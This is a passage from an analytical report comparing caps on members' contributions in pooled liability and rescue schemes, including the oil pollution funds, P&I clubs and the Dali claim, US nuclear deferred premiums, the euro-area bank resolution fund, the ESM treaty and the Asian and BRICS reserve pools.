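| Final cost to owner and insurer | 68.5 | 68.8 | 138.3 |
| Final cost to oil receivers | 231.5 | 231.2 | 161.7 |

For the smallest tanker, the agreements raise the amount the owner's side pays from 4.5 million SDR to 68.5 million. Small tankers can cause expensive spills. The *Terranova*, which sank in Manila Bay in July 2024, measured only 498 tons, yet people in the affected towns had filed 41,516 claims by the end of 2025. The IOPC Funds expect compensation to exceed the 20 million SDR that the owner's insurer will cover.

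It is less clear that owners were paying too little. An IOPC review of spills from 1978 to 2003 found that the two industries had shared the cost about equally over the long run. A 2016 review found that shipowners had borne 86 per cent. The agreements call for a correction if either side has borne more than 60 per cent, but the parties made none because claims from the large *Hebei Spirit* spill in South Korea in 2007 were still open.

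The delay was reasonable because owners bear most of the cost of ordinary spills and oil companies bear most of the cost of very large ones, so a single disaster can change which group paid more over a decade. The next review covers claims from February 2016 to February 2026. The IOPC Funds' *Record of Decisions of the November 2025 Sessions* (2025) notes that the insurers planned to present the results at the 2026 sessions.

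### Levies and arrears in 2025 and 2026

The 1992 Fund asked for £34.5 million by 1 March 2026: £15 million for the *Marine Honour*, £8 million for general costs, £6.5 million for the *Bow Jubail* spill in Rotterdam in 2018, and £5 million for the *Princess Empress*. A company that had received 10 million tonnes of oil in each of the years concerned owed about £236,000.

The Supplementary Fund charged nothing and had not had to pay for any spill by the end of 2025. Between the November 2025 sessions and 25 February 2026, the IOPC Funds learned of no new incident that might involve the 1992 Fund (IOPC Funds, 2026).

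Contributors to the 1992 Fund pay far more reliably than states pay the UN. By November 2025 the fund had received 99.58 per cent of all the contributions it had ever levied, although its annual report gives 98 per cent. The fund can charge interest and sue companies that don't pay, and the treaty requires a company's government to help enforce the debt. Sanctions can still block a payment. Iran told the November sessions that it had tried several times to settle its outstanding contributions but banks would not transfer the money.

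Missing reports are a bigger weakness, because the fund can't bill a company accurately without knowing how much oil it received. At the end of 2025, 30 member states had reports outstanding, and the Dominican Republic owed 26 years of reports. Unreported oil has much the same effect as a redistributing ceiling, because the fund divides the same bill by a smaller total and companies in countries that do report pay more per tonne.

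Since 2023 the fund's director has been able to send invoices based on estimates. The fund also withholds compensation from public authorities in countries that are at least two years behind with reports or payments. At the end of 2025 this rule applied to sixteen states, including Russia, where two tankers had spilled oil in 2024. Private claimants in those countries can still receive compensation, which protects victims but leaves their governments with less to lose from falling behind.

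### Spills from badly insured ships

When an owner or insurer doesn't pay, the 1992 Fund pays in its place, using money from oil companies. Victims lose no cover, because the owner's share counts towards the 203 million SDR total only once the owner has actually paid it.

The *Gulfstream* measured 4,925 tons and had no insurer, and investigators have not established who owned it. By the end of 2025, claims had reached $48.5 million, or about 35.5 million SDR. If the ship had been insured and in STOPIA, its owner would have covered the first 20 million SDR of the approved claims, but oil companies are paying for the whole spill.

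Even when a shipowner has an insurer, the fund may not recover the money it pays out. Comité Maritime International's *The IOPC Funds* describes two older cases. After the *Alfa I* sank near Piraeus in 2012, the fund paid the main clean-up contractor €12 million and tried to recover €5.26 million from the owner's insurer, which went into liquidation in 2018. By late 2025 the liquidator had found buyers for two of the insurer's buildings, for about €575,000 in total. After the *Nesa R3* sank off Oman in 2013, both the owner and the insurer refused to pay, and the fund doesn't expect to recover its money.

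These were small tankers. The bigger worry is the "shadow fleet" of older ships with unclear ownership and poor insurance that carry sanctioned oil. The IOPC Funds' *The Potential Impact of Sanctions on the International Liability and Compensation Regime* (2026) puts the fleet at 600 to 1,100 ships. In January 2026 two of them, carrying 48,000 and 116,000 cubic metres of crude, got into difficulty in the Mediterranean and needed tugs.

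If a properly insured tanker of 140,000 tons caused 750 million SDR of damage in a Supplementary Fund country, the owner's side would pay 89.8 million SDR under the convention and 273.5 million under TOPIA. If the ship had no insurance and its owner disappeared, oil companies would have to pay that 363 million SDR in addition to the rest. Neither fund now has a ceiling on the share that one country's companies would pay.

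### Charging the others or shrinking the fund

With the Supplementary Fund's early membership, the treatment of the cut-off amount could make a large difference to contributions. If the Fund had needed its maximum of 547 million SDR when Japan had 31.64 per cent of the oil, Japan's share in proportion to its oil would have been about 173 million SDR before any cap.

| Million SDR | Japanese companies pay | Other companies pay | Victims receive from the fund |
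|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 173.1 | 373.9 | 547.0 |
| 20% ceiling, redistributed | 109.4 | 437.6 | 547.0 |
| 20% ceiling, cut-off amount lost | 109.4 | 373.9 | 483.3 |

Japanese companies save 63.7 million SDR under either ceiling. If that amount is redistributed, companies elsewhere pay it; otherwise victims receive less compensation, including Japanese victims if the spill is in Japan. Redistribution is therefore better for a large member, whose companies pay less while it keeps full cover at home. The nuclear convention is stricter with large members because it has no ceiling for the host state.

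Other countries could accept redistribution in the oil funds partly because it cost little per tonne. Even in this extreme case, the surcharge on companies outside Japan would have been about 0.11 SDR, or 16 US cents, on a tonne of oil worth hundreds of dollars. The arrangement was also temporary, and the companies paying the surcharge were spread over many countries. A nuclear fund with few members and one dominant reactor fleet would have to charge its other members much more.

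Redistribution makes members more dependent on one another. When a large country leaves a fund that must still raise the same total, everyone else's bill goes up, and that could lead others to leave too. Under the 1992 Fund's treaty, a member that expects a departure to raise contributions significantly can request an emergency meeting. If members at the meeting agree that it will, any of them can leave on the same date as the first country. Companies in the departing countries must still contribute to the cost of spills that happened before those countries left.

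## Limits on what members can be charged after a loss

Pools of firms that pay for one another's losses, such as shipowners, nuclear operators and banks, limit what they can charge a member for one loss, in one year, or both. Companies that pay into the oil funds owe a few pence per tonne for a typical spill, but without a limit, one disaster could bankrupt some members of a pool. A bankrupt member pays nothing, which leaves the others with higher bills or the victims with less compensation.

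### Shipowners and the final call

The 12 P&I clubs of the International Group keep some of the risk above $100 million, where their outside reinsurance begins. They do this through Hydra, a Bermuda company with a separate account for each club. Hydra reinsures the clubs' shared layer from $30 million to $100 million (International Group of P&I Clubs, *Reinsurance*). For 2026/27 it also bears a yearly deductible of $103.6 million in the lowest layer of outside reinsurance, which runs from $100 million to $750 million (Gard, *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year arranged through the International Group*, 2025).

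Clubs can charge an owner at most 2.5 per cent of a ship's liability limit under the 1976 convention for each overspill claim, meaning a claim that exceeds the main reinsurance. The Swedish Club's *Rule 24 Overspill calls* specifies that this is the limit for property damage, excluding the separate limit for deaths and injuries. Two overspill claims in a year could cost an owner 5 per cent of that limit. The clubs use one convention as a common measure wherever the accident happens because countries have different laws on shipowners' liability, and some have no limit at all.

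The Shipowners' Club explains that the clubs share an overspill claim in proportion to the most that each can raise. Suppose a claim exceeds all the reinsurance by $250 million, and there are only two clubs. The ships in the first have 1976 limits totalling $80 billion, and those in the second $20 billion. The first club can raise at most $2 billion and the second $500 million, so they pay $200 million and $50 million. Every ship owes 0.25 per cent of its limit, a tenth of the 2.5 per cent maximum. A ship with a $20 million limit owes $50,000.

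Members have never had to pay an overspill call. The London P&I Club tells its members that the extra $1 billion of overspill reinsurance protects them from such calls on claims of up to $3.35 billion. Oil pollution claims can't trigger a call either, because the clubs limit that cover to $1 billion.

### The *Dali* claim

The container ship *Dali* lost power on 26 March 2024 and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six workers. Its owner and manager first tried to limit their liability to about $43.7 million (S&P Global (2024)). A claim of that size would have cost their club, Britannia, $10 million and the shared layer $33.7 million, and outside reinsurers would have paid nothing.

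The eventual cost was far higher. In October 2024 the owner and operator agreed to pay the US government $102 million, which covered clearing the shipping channel (Insurance Journal, 2026). In May 2026 they settled with Maryland for $2.25 billion (Maryland Office of the Attorney General, *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators*, 2026). Rosanes, in *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory*, puts the whole claim at more than $2.8 billion, the largest in the P&I market's history and the first to reach the overspill reinsurance.

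The layers in force at the time, which West P&I's *Group Reinsurance Rates 2024/25* describes, divide a $2.8 billion claim as follows.

| Part of the claim | Who pays | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | Britannia | 10 |
| $10 million to $100 million | The 12 clubs together | 90 |
| $100 million to $2.1 billion | Main reinsurance programme | 2,000 |
| $2.1 billion to $3.1 billion | Overspill reinsurance | 700 |
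| Above $3.1 billion | Shipowners, through calls | 0 |

The clubs' own layers cover less than 4 per cent of the claim, not counting anything they pay through Hydra. A claim $300 million larger would have used up the reinsurance. The US Department of Justice has put the economic loss at $5 billion or more, according to Container News' *Dali owners settle USD 2.25 billion Maryland claim*. If the owner had been liable for $5 billion, the clubs would have had to raise $1.9 billion from their members.

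The ceiling on calls does not limit what reinsurers charge in later years. In Gard's circular, the 2026 reinsurance rate for container ships rises by 15 per cent, to $1.0237 per gross ton, while the rate for crude oil tankers and similar ships falls by 8 per cent. A container ship of 100,000 gross tons pays about $102,000 for the year. Reinsurers set those rates before they knew the full cost of the *Dali* loss, which has since grown by $1.3 billion (Insurance Business' *Baltimore bridge loss balloons to $2.8 billion as it rewrites marine record*). Lockton's *Baltimore bridge collapse* advises owners to budget for a further increase of 15 to 20 per cent in 2027 and suggests that the clubs may have to keep a larger layer of the risk themselves.

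Some owners find even a small, capped exposure too much. The Shipowners' Club reports that owners who leave for fixed-price commercial insurers often cite the possibility of calls.

### Deferred premiums for American reactors

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created a domestic pool for US nuclear power plants, and some proposals for AI liability use this pool as a model. Each plant's owner buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs the public more than that, the owners of all reactors with a capacity of at least 100 megawatts share the excess through deferred premiums. They pay the same amount for each reactor, whatever its size or safety record.

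The deferred premium for one accident is capped at $158.026 million per reactor, with no more than $24.714 million due in a calendar year, according to the eCFR (2026), the online edition of US federal regulations. A surcharge of up to 5 per cent can be added. The pool had 95 reactors in July 2025, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The maximum deferred premiums from 95 reactors total $15.01 billion. Adding the plant's own insurance brings the total to $15.51 billion, or $16.26 billion with the full surcharge.

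Every reactor that leaves the pool takes $158 million of cover with it.

| Reactors in the pool | Insurance plus deferred premiums | With full surcharge | Most the owners pay in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | $15.51 billion | $16.26 billion | $2.35 billion |
| 85 | $13.93 billion | $14.60 billion | $2.10 billion |
| 75 | $12.35 billion | $12.94 billion | $1.85 billion |
| 50 | $8.40 billion | $8.80 billion | $1.24 billion |

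Depending on the size of the accident, a reactor's closure either raises what the other owners are charged or reduces what victims receive. For a $10 billion accident, the owners share $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor when there are 95. With 75 reactors, the charge rises to about $127 million per reactor, and the victims are still fully compensated. At 60 reactors, every owner reaches the ceiling, and any further closures reduce the victims' compensation, except for what the surcharge can add.

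A reactor can stay in the pool for some time after it closes. The 95 reactors include Unit 1 at San Onofre in California, which stopped operating in 1992. Replacing large reactors with small ones can also reduce the total. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the example of a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors, which the law would treat as one reactor. Its operator would owe at most $165.9 million including the surcharge, compared with $995.6 million for six large reactors. Operators of the 77-megawatt reactors designed by NuScale would owe no deferred premiums for them.

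The ceiling applies to each accident, so an owner can owe several times that amount if there is more than one. The Congressional Research Service assumes that releases from three reactors at one site, as at Fukushima, would trigger three sets of deferred premiums. Owners could then owe almost $498 million for each reactor in the pool, and the yearly maximum per reactor would also triple, to about $74 million.

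Owners must show every year that they can pay, for example with a letter of credit or accounts showing that the cash would be available within three months. If an owner fails to pay, the NRC may pay in its place and take a claim on its property. The NRC can also suspend the licence of an owner that could repay the money but doesn't.

No accident has been expensive enough to test these rules. The most expensive so far, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million, well within the layer they cover. Critics call the limit on the industry's liability a subsidy, because owners owe nothing above it and Congress would have to decide whether to provide more.

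### Extra calls on euro-area banks

A bank's ordinary advance contribution to the Single Resolution Fund depends on its liabilities, excluding its own capital and guaranteed deposits, and is adjusted for risk. Contributions can therefore differ between banks, unlike the charges for American reactors. Banks' combined contributions in a year may not exceed 12.5 per cent of the fund's target, which is roughly €10 billion if the target is about €81 billion, the fund's size at the end of 2025.

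If the Single Resolution Fund runs out, it can make extra calls. The European Union regulation governing the fund, as consolidated in June 2026, limits these each year to three times the ordinary contributions, the same limit that national funds have. This worked while the fund was filling up, but the fund has now reached its target, and the Single Resolution Board expected to collect nothing in 2026, for the third year in a row. Because the limit is a multiple of ordinary contributions, the fund has little or no power to make extra calls until those contributions resume, which would happen if a bank rescue took the fund below its target.

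The European Union (2026) has amended the rule for this reason. From 11 May 2028 the limit will be three times 12.5 per cent of the target, whatever banks paid in ordinary contributions. With a target of €81 billion, the fund could then call for about €30 billion a year.

The limit on ordinary contributions has caused a different problem, because it left no room for the target to grow. The fund had eight years, from 2016 to 2023, to reach its target, and eight payments at the maximum of 12.5 per cent of the target add up to exactly 100 per cent. Suppose the expected target is €60 billion for the first four years and €80 billion for the next four. Four payments of €7.5 billion and four of €10 billion raise €70 billion, which is €10 billion short.

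Protected deposits grew sharply from 2020, and several banks challenged the contributions they had to pay for 2022 and 2023. The EU's General Court annulled the decisions as they applied to those banks, and the Board and the Council of the EU appealed. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Spielmann* (2026) summarises the advice the court received on 8 September 2026. Dean Spielmann accepted that the Board could not have reached the target within the limit, but concluded that the limit was still binding. The judges don't have to follow his opinion, but if they do, the ceiling on contributions will take priority over the amount legislators wanted the fund to hold.

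The same conflict could return after a large rescue. If the fund falls below two thirds of its target, contributions must be high enough to refill it within six years. Six annual contributions at the 12.5 per cent limit would raise 75 per cent of the target, so a fund with less than a quarter of its target left could not be refilled on time from ordinary contributions without exceeding the limit.

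### Survival and delay

Yearly limits let owners pay a large bill out of income. A company with 20 American reactors could owe almost $3.2 billion for one accident, but it would pay no more than $494 million in any year. The yearly limit matters most if the accident also reduces the company's revenue. After Fukushima, Japan shut down its other reactors, and American owners in that position would have to pay while their plants earned nothing. Banks face a similar problem because one bank often fails when others are weak.

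The yearly limit on premiums delays compensation. An owner paying the maximum each year needs seven payments to reach $158 million. If an accident used the whole American pool of $15.5 billion, the insurance and the first year's premiums would provide $2.85 billion, or 18 per cent. After three years victims would have received about half. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the seven payments are worth about 12 per cent less than one immediate payment, and the victims bear that loss unless someone advances the money or pays interest. Once payouts pass 15 per cent of the total, roughly the amount the owners would pay in the first year, a federal court must also approve a plan for deciding which claims come first.

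The bank fund can't wait several years for contributions, because a failing bank may need support within days. It may borrow and repay the loan from later contributions. If paying an extra call would endanger a bank, the Board can also postpone the call for six months at a time. The European Commission defended this partly by arguing that large bills could reduce lending to the wider economy. Borrowing gives the fund money before members pay, but it works only if lenders trust the members to pay eventually. A low yearly limit on contributions makes the loan longer and more expensive.

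Shipowners have a ceiling for each claim, and they pay reinsurers to cover losses well before a call becomes necessary. They therefore needed neither instalments nor a loan for the *Dali*.

### Why members inspect one another

A firm that may have to pay for another's accident has a reason to check how carefully the other operates, but the reason is weak for any one member. If each American reactor had a one in 100,000 chance a year of an accident that used up the whole pool, halving the risk at one reactor would save the owner of another about $790 a year in expected deferred premiums. The saving across all 95 reactors would be about $75,000. An inspection costing $20,000 a year would therefore be worthwhile for the group but not for any single owner, so owners do better to pay for a joint inspectorate.

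American nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. About every two years, INPO sends a team that includes staff from other companies to each plant to evaluate it. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that the operators own, has used INPO's ratings in setting premiums. Owners have little choice but to take the ratings seriously, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up a plant site, and this mutual is the only company that provides it.

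The deferred premiums are probably not the main reason for these inspections. The NRC's rule on guaranteeing them dates from January 1977, but the operators created INPO only after the accident two years later. In the example above, halving the risk at every reactor would save the owners just $7 million a year in expected premiums. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees gave more weight to another shared danger, that a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them.

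INPO's record also shows that inspection does little without a penalty. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC found that operators were sleeping on duty and shut the plant down in 1987. American plants became more reliable in the following decades, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much the industry's inspections contributed, because the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period and INPO keeps its plant reports confidential.

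In shipping, the clubs send surveyors to many older ships before insuring them and can make repairs a condition of cover. Each club bears the first layer of a claim alone, which gives it a reason to be careful even though all the clubs share the next layer. Governments and the societies that certify ships also inspect them, so the effect of the clubs' checks is hard to measure.

Euro-area banks rely on public supervisors and risk-adjusted contributions, but banks have monitored one another in the past. In a 1990 study, the economist Charles Calomiris compared six American states that set up bank insurance schemes before the Civil War. In Indiana, Ohio and Iowa, banks guaranteed one another's debts without a fixed ceiling, and a board that included their representatives could inspect and close banks. No member of the Indiana scheme failed in about thirty years.

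New York's scheme charged each bank at most 0.5 per cent of its capital a year, and a series of bank failures in the early 1840s exhausted the fund. Calomiris concluded that schemes with limited charges gave banks too little reason to monitor one another and raised too little money in a crisis. The three successful schemes had no ceiling, but they also had no more than a few dozen banks each. Small groups are easier to monitor, so the lack of a ceiling may not fully explain their success.

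## Limits on guarantees and drawings in financial rescue funds

A rescue fund can lend money promised by other states to a government that can no longer borrow at a rate it can afford, or to a central bank that is short of dollars. These funds limit both how much a member may have to provide and how much they lend. A rescue loan costs the members nothing if the borrower repays it, so the limit on a member's contribution applies mainly to a guarantee the member hopes never to honour.

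### Capital and lending in the euro-area fund

The European Stability Mechanism (ESM), which opened in 2012, borrows on the bond markets and lends to euro-area governments that accept conditions on their economic policy. Its 21 members have subscribed €714.7 billion of capital, including €81.7 billion they have paid in. The capital backs the fund's bonds, and each member's portion broadly follows its share of the European Central Bank's capital. Germany's portion is 26.5 per cent, or €189.5 billion, and Malta's is 0.09 per cent, or €632 million.

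Under the treaty of the European Stability Mechanism, a loss on a loan falls first on the fund's reserves and then on the paid-in capital. After that, the fund calls for more capital from its members. The governors, who are the members' finance ministers, can make a call at any time if they agree unanimously. The directors can make one by simple majority to replace paid-in capital that losses have used up. If the fund might otherwise miss a payment to its creditors, the managing director must make the call. A member that doesn't pay can't vote until it has paid.

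The initial lending limit of €500 billion is 70 per cent of today's capital. The difference protects the fund's creditors if some members can't pay. If Italy and Spain, which hold 29.1 per cent of the capital between them, paid nothing, the other members' portions would still total €507 billion.

The treaty doesn't limit what one government can borrow. The governors decide on each loan, normally by unanimous vote. In an emergency 85 per cent of the votes is enough, so Germany, France and Italy can each still block a loan. The fund has lent about €110 billion, to Spain, Cyprus and Greece.

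New members add to the fund's capital. Before Bulgaria joined, the fund had 7,093,966 shares of €100,000 each, or €709.4 billion, according to ESM (2026). Bulgaria became a member on 29 June 2026 and subscribed €5.3 billion. This accounts for the whole increase in capital, so the other members' combined maximum contribution stayed the same. A poorer country subscribes less capital for its first twelve years in the euro, and Latvia's reduction ended in January 2026.

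### Two clauses about the same call

Article 8(5) of the treaty limits each member's liability "in all circumstances" to its portion of the capital. Article 25(2) requires a "revised increased capital call" on all members when one fails to pay towards losses or the fund's debts. It sets no maximum for this call and does not mention Article 8(5).

The two clauses are compatible for most calls. If the fund calls for €100 billion, Germany owes €26.5 billion and Italy €17.5 billion. If Italy doesn't pay and the fund divides Italy's share among the other members, Germany owes €32.1 billion. Germany has already paid in €21.7 billion, so it can owe another €167.8 billion before it reaches its limit. If Italy later settles its debt, the fund returns the extra money to the other members.

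Articles 25(2) and 8(5) conflict once the members that can still pay reach their limits. Suppose the fund has lent the full €500 billion and recovers none of it. Paid-in capital covers €81.7 billion, and calls must raise the other €418.3 billion. If Italy, Spain, Greece and Portugal all fail to pay, the remaining members can still owe at most €415.8 billion in total. Article 25(2), read alone, would charge Germany €168.8 billion, about €1 billion more than Article 8(5) allows. If the Article 8(5) limit applies, the fund would be €2.6 billion short and might default on its bonds.

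That case is very unlikely, since it combines a total loss on every loan with default by four governments. But the treaty makes such defaults more likely by requiring governments to meet capital calls even while they are borrowing from the fund. The governments least able to pay therefore still owe capital, which makes a rule like Article 25(2) useful to creditors.

### The German ruling of September 2012

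Germany held just over 27 per cent of the original capital, and the treaty could not take effect until states holding 90 per cent of it had ratified, so a German refusal would have stopped the fund from opening. Opponents of the treaty asked the Federal Constitutional Court to block ratification. According to ForexLive, they argued that Germany could have to pay more than the €190 billion it had agreed to.

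On 12 September the Federal Constitutional Court allowed ratification on two conditions, set out in *Applications for the issue of temporary injunctions* (2012). Germany had to ensure under international law that its total payments would not exceed its share of the fund's capital, then €190,024,800,000, unless its representative agreed to more. It also had to ensure that the fund's secrecy rules would not keep information from the German parliament. If these reservations proved ineffective, Germany had to declare that it did not wish to be bound by the treaty at all.

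The judges thought Article 8(5) probably limited the increased calls, but they could not rule out the opposite reading because Article 25(2) names no maximum and exists to protect the fund's creditworthiness in an emergency. Under the German constitution, parliament must keep control of public spending. It may not set up a permanent scheme that makes the country liable for other states' decisions when the cost is hard to calculate. The court therefore required a clarification, even though the chance of an unlimited bill was small.

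The court did not object to the size of Germany's €190 billion commitment. It left parliament wide discretion to judge whether Germany could afford it and whether having no rescue fund would be more dangerous. It also told parliament to make sure that Germany could pay its full share, up to the limit, at any time, because the country would lose its vote if it missed a payment.

The other members accepted the German interpretation within fifteen days. On 27 September their representatives declared in Brussels that no provision of the treaty could require a member to pay more than its portion "without prior agreement of each Member's representative and due regard to national procedures". Overheid.nl's *Verdrag tot instelling van het Europees Stabiliteitsmechanisme*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, reproduces the declaration and describes this limit as an essential basis for the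 states' consent. Germany ratified the treaty on the day of the declaration, and it took effect.

The declaration applies to every member, so the limit that one court demanded for Germany also protects members such as Malta and Finland. It resolves the conflict in favour of Article 8(5), which leaves the fund's creditors to bear any loss beyond what members can be required to pay. Germany's limit has since fallen by about €570 million, even though the fund's capital has grown. When a member's temporary reduction ends, it takes over part of the other members' shares, which probably explains the fall.

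### Voters, investors and the size of the fund

Critics of such limits often argue that a firm maximum reassures voters but makes investors doubt the fund. The evidence on voters is limited. *Judicial Restraint and the Return to Openness*, an article about the German Constitutional Court's ruling on the ESM, cites a YouGov survey in which 54 per cent of Germans wanted the court to stop ratification, even though the treaty already had a liability clause. The survey was taken before the ruling, so it can't show whether the court's clarification changed anyone's mind. Politicians did find the limit useful. Guido Westerwelle called it "necessary and correct" in the German Federal Foreign Office's *Foreign Minister Westerwelle on the Constitutional Court's ruling on the ESM* (2012).

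The ESM can lend up to €500 billion and has more than €700 billion of capital from its members, which keeps its capital above its debts. That margin protects investors who hold the ESM's own bonds, but those who hold Italian or Spanish bonds need the fund to be large enough to support Italy or Spain. In 2011 Italy owed about €1.9 trillion and Spain about €0.7 trillion, together more than five times the lending limit.

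A rescue fund that is too small can make investors sell a government's bonds earlier. Suppose a government must repay €300 billion of bonds over two years and the fund can lend it only €200 billion. Investors whose bonds mature last expect the money to run out before their turn, so they sell now. The government then must pay higher interest on new borrowing and needs the fund sooner. If the fund could lend the whole €300 billion, these investors would have much less reason to sell early.

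Events in the euro crisis fit this account. Italy's ten-year borrowing cost passed 7 per cent in November 2011, when the euro area had a temporary rescue fund with a fixed lending capacity and had already agreed to create the ESM. Spain's passed 7.5 per cent in July 2012, five months after governments signed the ESM treaty. Later that month the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, promised to do whatever it took to preserve the euro. On 6 September the ECB announced a plan under which it could buy the bonds of governments in an ESM programme, with no limit set in advance on the amount. Spanish borrowing costs fell below 6 per cent within days, although the ECB has never bought a bond under this plan.

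The German ruling came six days later and is a partial test of whether firm limits in themselves worry investors. It made the members' limits harder to exceed, yet the euro rose to a four-month high that day, and Italian and Spanish borrowing costs stayed well below their July levels. The test is weak because the ruling also removed the much larger danger that there would be no fund, and the ECB had just calmed the markets.

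On balance, the crisis supports the criticism that the limit was too small much more strongly than the criticism that it was firm. A vague maximum of about €500 billion would still have been too small for Italy and Spain together. A limit large enough to cover their whole debt would have needed about €3.7 trillion of capital at the ESM's current ratio of capital to lending. Germany's share would have been almost €1 trillion, more than a third of its annual output at the time.

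The euro area instead combined a limited guarantee from governments with an open-ended promise from the central bank. Borrowing from the ECB would have allowed the ESM to lend far more without new capital, but Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that EU law forbids it. The court left the legality of the ECB's own programme for later proceedings.

### Contributions and drawings in the Chiang Mai arrangement

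The Chiang Mai Initiative Multilateralisation is a rescue pool shared by ten south-east Asian countries, China, Japan, South Korea and Hong Kong. The members have promised one another $240 billion but keep the money in their own reserves. A member in difficulty exchanges its own currency for the others' dollars and later reverses the exchange with interest.

Each member's maximum drawing is its promised contribution multiplied by a fixed number, the purchasing multiple. Indonesia has promised $9.104 billion and has a multiple of 2.5, so it can draw up to $22.76 billion. It can draw 40 per cent of that without an IMF lending programme, which equals its promised contribution because 40 per cent of 2.5 is 1. To draw the rest, it needs an IMF programme, which comes with conditions on economic policy.

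The Japanese Ministry of Finance's *CMIM Contributions, Maximum Arrangement Amount and Voting-Power Distribution* lists the terms for every member. The table below shows a selection, along with the similar arrangement among the BRICS countries.

| $ billion | Contribution | Multiple | Maximum drawing | Without an IMF programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chiang Mai** | | | | |
| Japan | 76.8 | 0.5 | 38.4 | 15.4 |
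| China, excluding Hong Kong | 68.4 | 0.5 | 34.2 | 13.7 |
| South Korea | 38.4 | 1 | 38.4 | 15.4 |
| Indonesia | 9.1 | 2.5 | 22.8 | 9.1 |
| Hong Kong | 8.4 | 2.5 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Vietnam | 2.0 | 5 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Laos | 0.06 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| **BRICS** | | | | |
| China | 41 | 0.5 | 20.5 | 6.15 |
| Brazil, Russia and India, each | 18 | 1 | 18 | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 |

Hong Kong's multiple would allow it to draw $21 billion, but because it is not a member of the IMF, it can draw only 40 per cent of that.

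The share of its maximum that a member can draw without an IMF programme has grown. It was 20 per cent when the pool began in 2010 with $120 billion, according to *Swap Lines*, from Yale's New Bagehot Project. Members doubled the pool and raised the share to 30 per cent in July 2014 (*Chiang Mai Initiative Multilateralization* (2022)). They raised it to 40 per cent in March 2021, according to AMRO (2021), the research office that monitors the region's economies for the pool. Indonesia contributed $4.77 billion in 2010, according to the HKMA's *CMIM Contributions and Purchasing Multiples*. Under the 2010 terms, it could draw $2.4 billion without an IMF programme, about a quarter of what it can draw now.

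The IMF link protects the lenders. AMRO (2026) explains that the 40 per cent threshold has acted as a safeguard, especially in the early years when the pool had no policy conditions of its own. The link also requires a member in serious trouble to turn to the IMF, which many Asian governments have wanted to avoid since the 1997 crisis.

### The BRICS arrangement and its order of rules

Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa signed the treaty for their $100 billion Contingent Reserve Arrangement in July 2014. The treaty took effect a year later (RSPP's *The Contingent Reserve Arrangement Treaty comes into force*). The arrangement works much like the Chiang Mai pool, but members can draw only 30 per cent of their maximum without an IMF programme. They must repay such a drawing within six months, though they can renew it up to three times.

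India's multiplier is 1, so it can draw up to $18 billion, the same amount as its contribution. The other members lend in proportion to their own commitments, which total $82 billion. For a full drawing, China would provide $9 billion, Brazil and Russia $3.95 billion each, and South Africa $1.1 billion. Without an IMF programme, India could draw $5.4 billion, of which China would provide $2.7 billion.

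Under the BRICS treaty, a member may opt out of a loan if its own reserves are under strain or it has suffered a war or natural disaster. The other members then cover its share, but "in no event shall any Party be required to provide more resources" than it has committed (BRICS, 2016). If the others reach that limit, the borrower receives less. The ESM treaty leaves unclear whether a similar increase in a member's contribution could exceed its maximum.

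The limit could take effect if a crisis spread, because the treaty suspends a borrower's duty to lend, so each new drawing falls on fewer members. If Brazil, Russia and India each drew $18 billion in turn, China would have lent $36.6 billion and South Africa $4.5 billion. If South Africa then asked for its maximum of $10 billion, only China could lend, and it would have just $4.4 billion left. The ESM instead keeps its borrowers liable for calls. This makes the total guarantee look larger, but part of it depends on governments that may be unable to pay.

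### Why large contributors receive low multiples

A member can't borrow from itself, so its drawing has to come from the other members' promises. If a member provides a fraction *f* of a pool, the others provide 1 − *f*, and the highest multiple of its contribution that they can cover is (1 − *f*)/*f*. Japan provides 32 per cent of the Chiang Mai pool, so its multiple can't exceed about 2.1. At Indonesia's multiple of 2.5, Japan could claim $192 billion from members that have promised only $163 billion. The highest possible multiple is 1.4 for China in the BRICS pool and about 25 for Indonesia in the Chiang Mai pool.

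This arithmetic explains why the multiples must differ, but not why Japan and China accept a multiple of 0.5. A likely reason is that the other members want money left for a second borrower. At a multiple of 0.5, a full drawing by Japan would use 24 per cent of the other members' promised contributions. At a multiple of 1, it would use 47 per cent. A full drawing by Indonesia uses only 10 per cent.

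Large contributors also need the pool less. China has more than $3 trillion of reserves, and Japan can obtain dollars directly from the US Federal Reserve. They join mainly as lenders and gain influence in return. Japan has 28.4 per cent of the votes in the Chiang Mai pool, and China and Hong Kong together have the same share. A small country has little to lend and joins so that it can borrow. Laos promises $60 million and can draw $300 million, at almost no cost to Japan.

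China can be outvoted in the BRICS pool, however. If the members that would provide a loan can't reach consensus, they decide by a simple majority of weighted votes. The treaty's formula gives China 39.95 per cent of the votes, Brazil, Russia and India 18.1 per cent each, and South Africa 5.75 per cent. If India asks for a loan, Brazil, Russia and South Africa together have 51 per cent of the lenders' votes and could approve it over China's objection. China would then have to provide half of the money unless it had grounds for opting out. Its low multiple, which caps its own borrowing, doesn't limit how often it has to lend.

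### Unused promises and the changes of 2025 and 2026

According to AMRO, no member has ever drawn on the Chiang Mai pool, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. AMRO attributes this partly to the region's resilience and to the other sources of help available, and adds that no euro-area government drew on the credit line the ESM offered in 2020 either. No member is known to have drawn on the BRICS arrangement.

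An unused pool may still be valuable, because a credible promise to lend can prevent the panic that would make a loan necessary. But investors have never seen whether Chiang Mai members would pay promptly. As with the self-enforcing agreements discussed earlier, a lender could decide in a crisis that keeping its dollars was worth more than staying in the pool.

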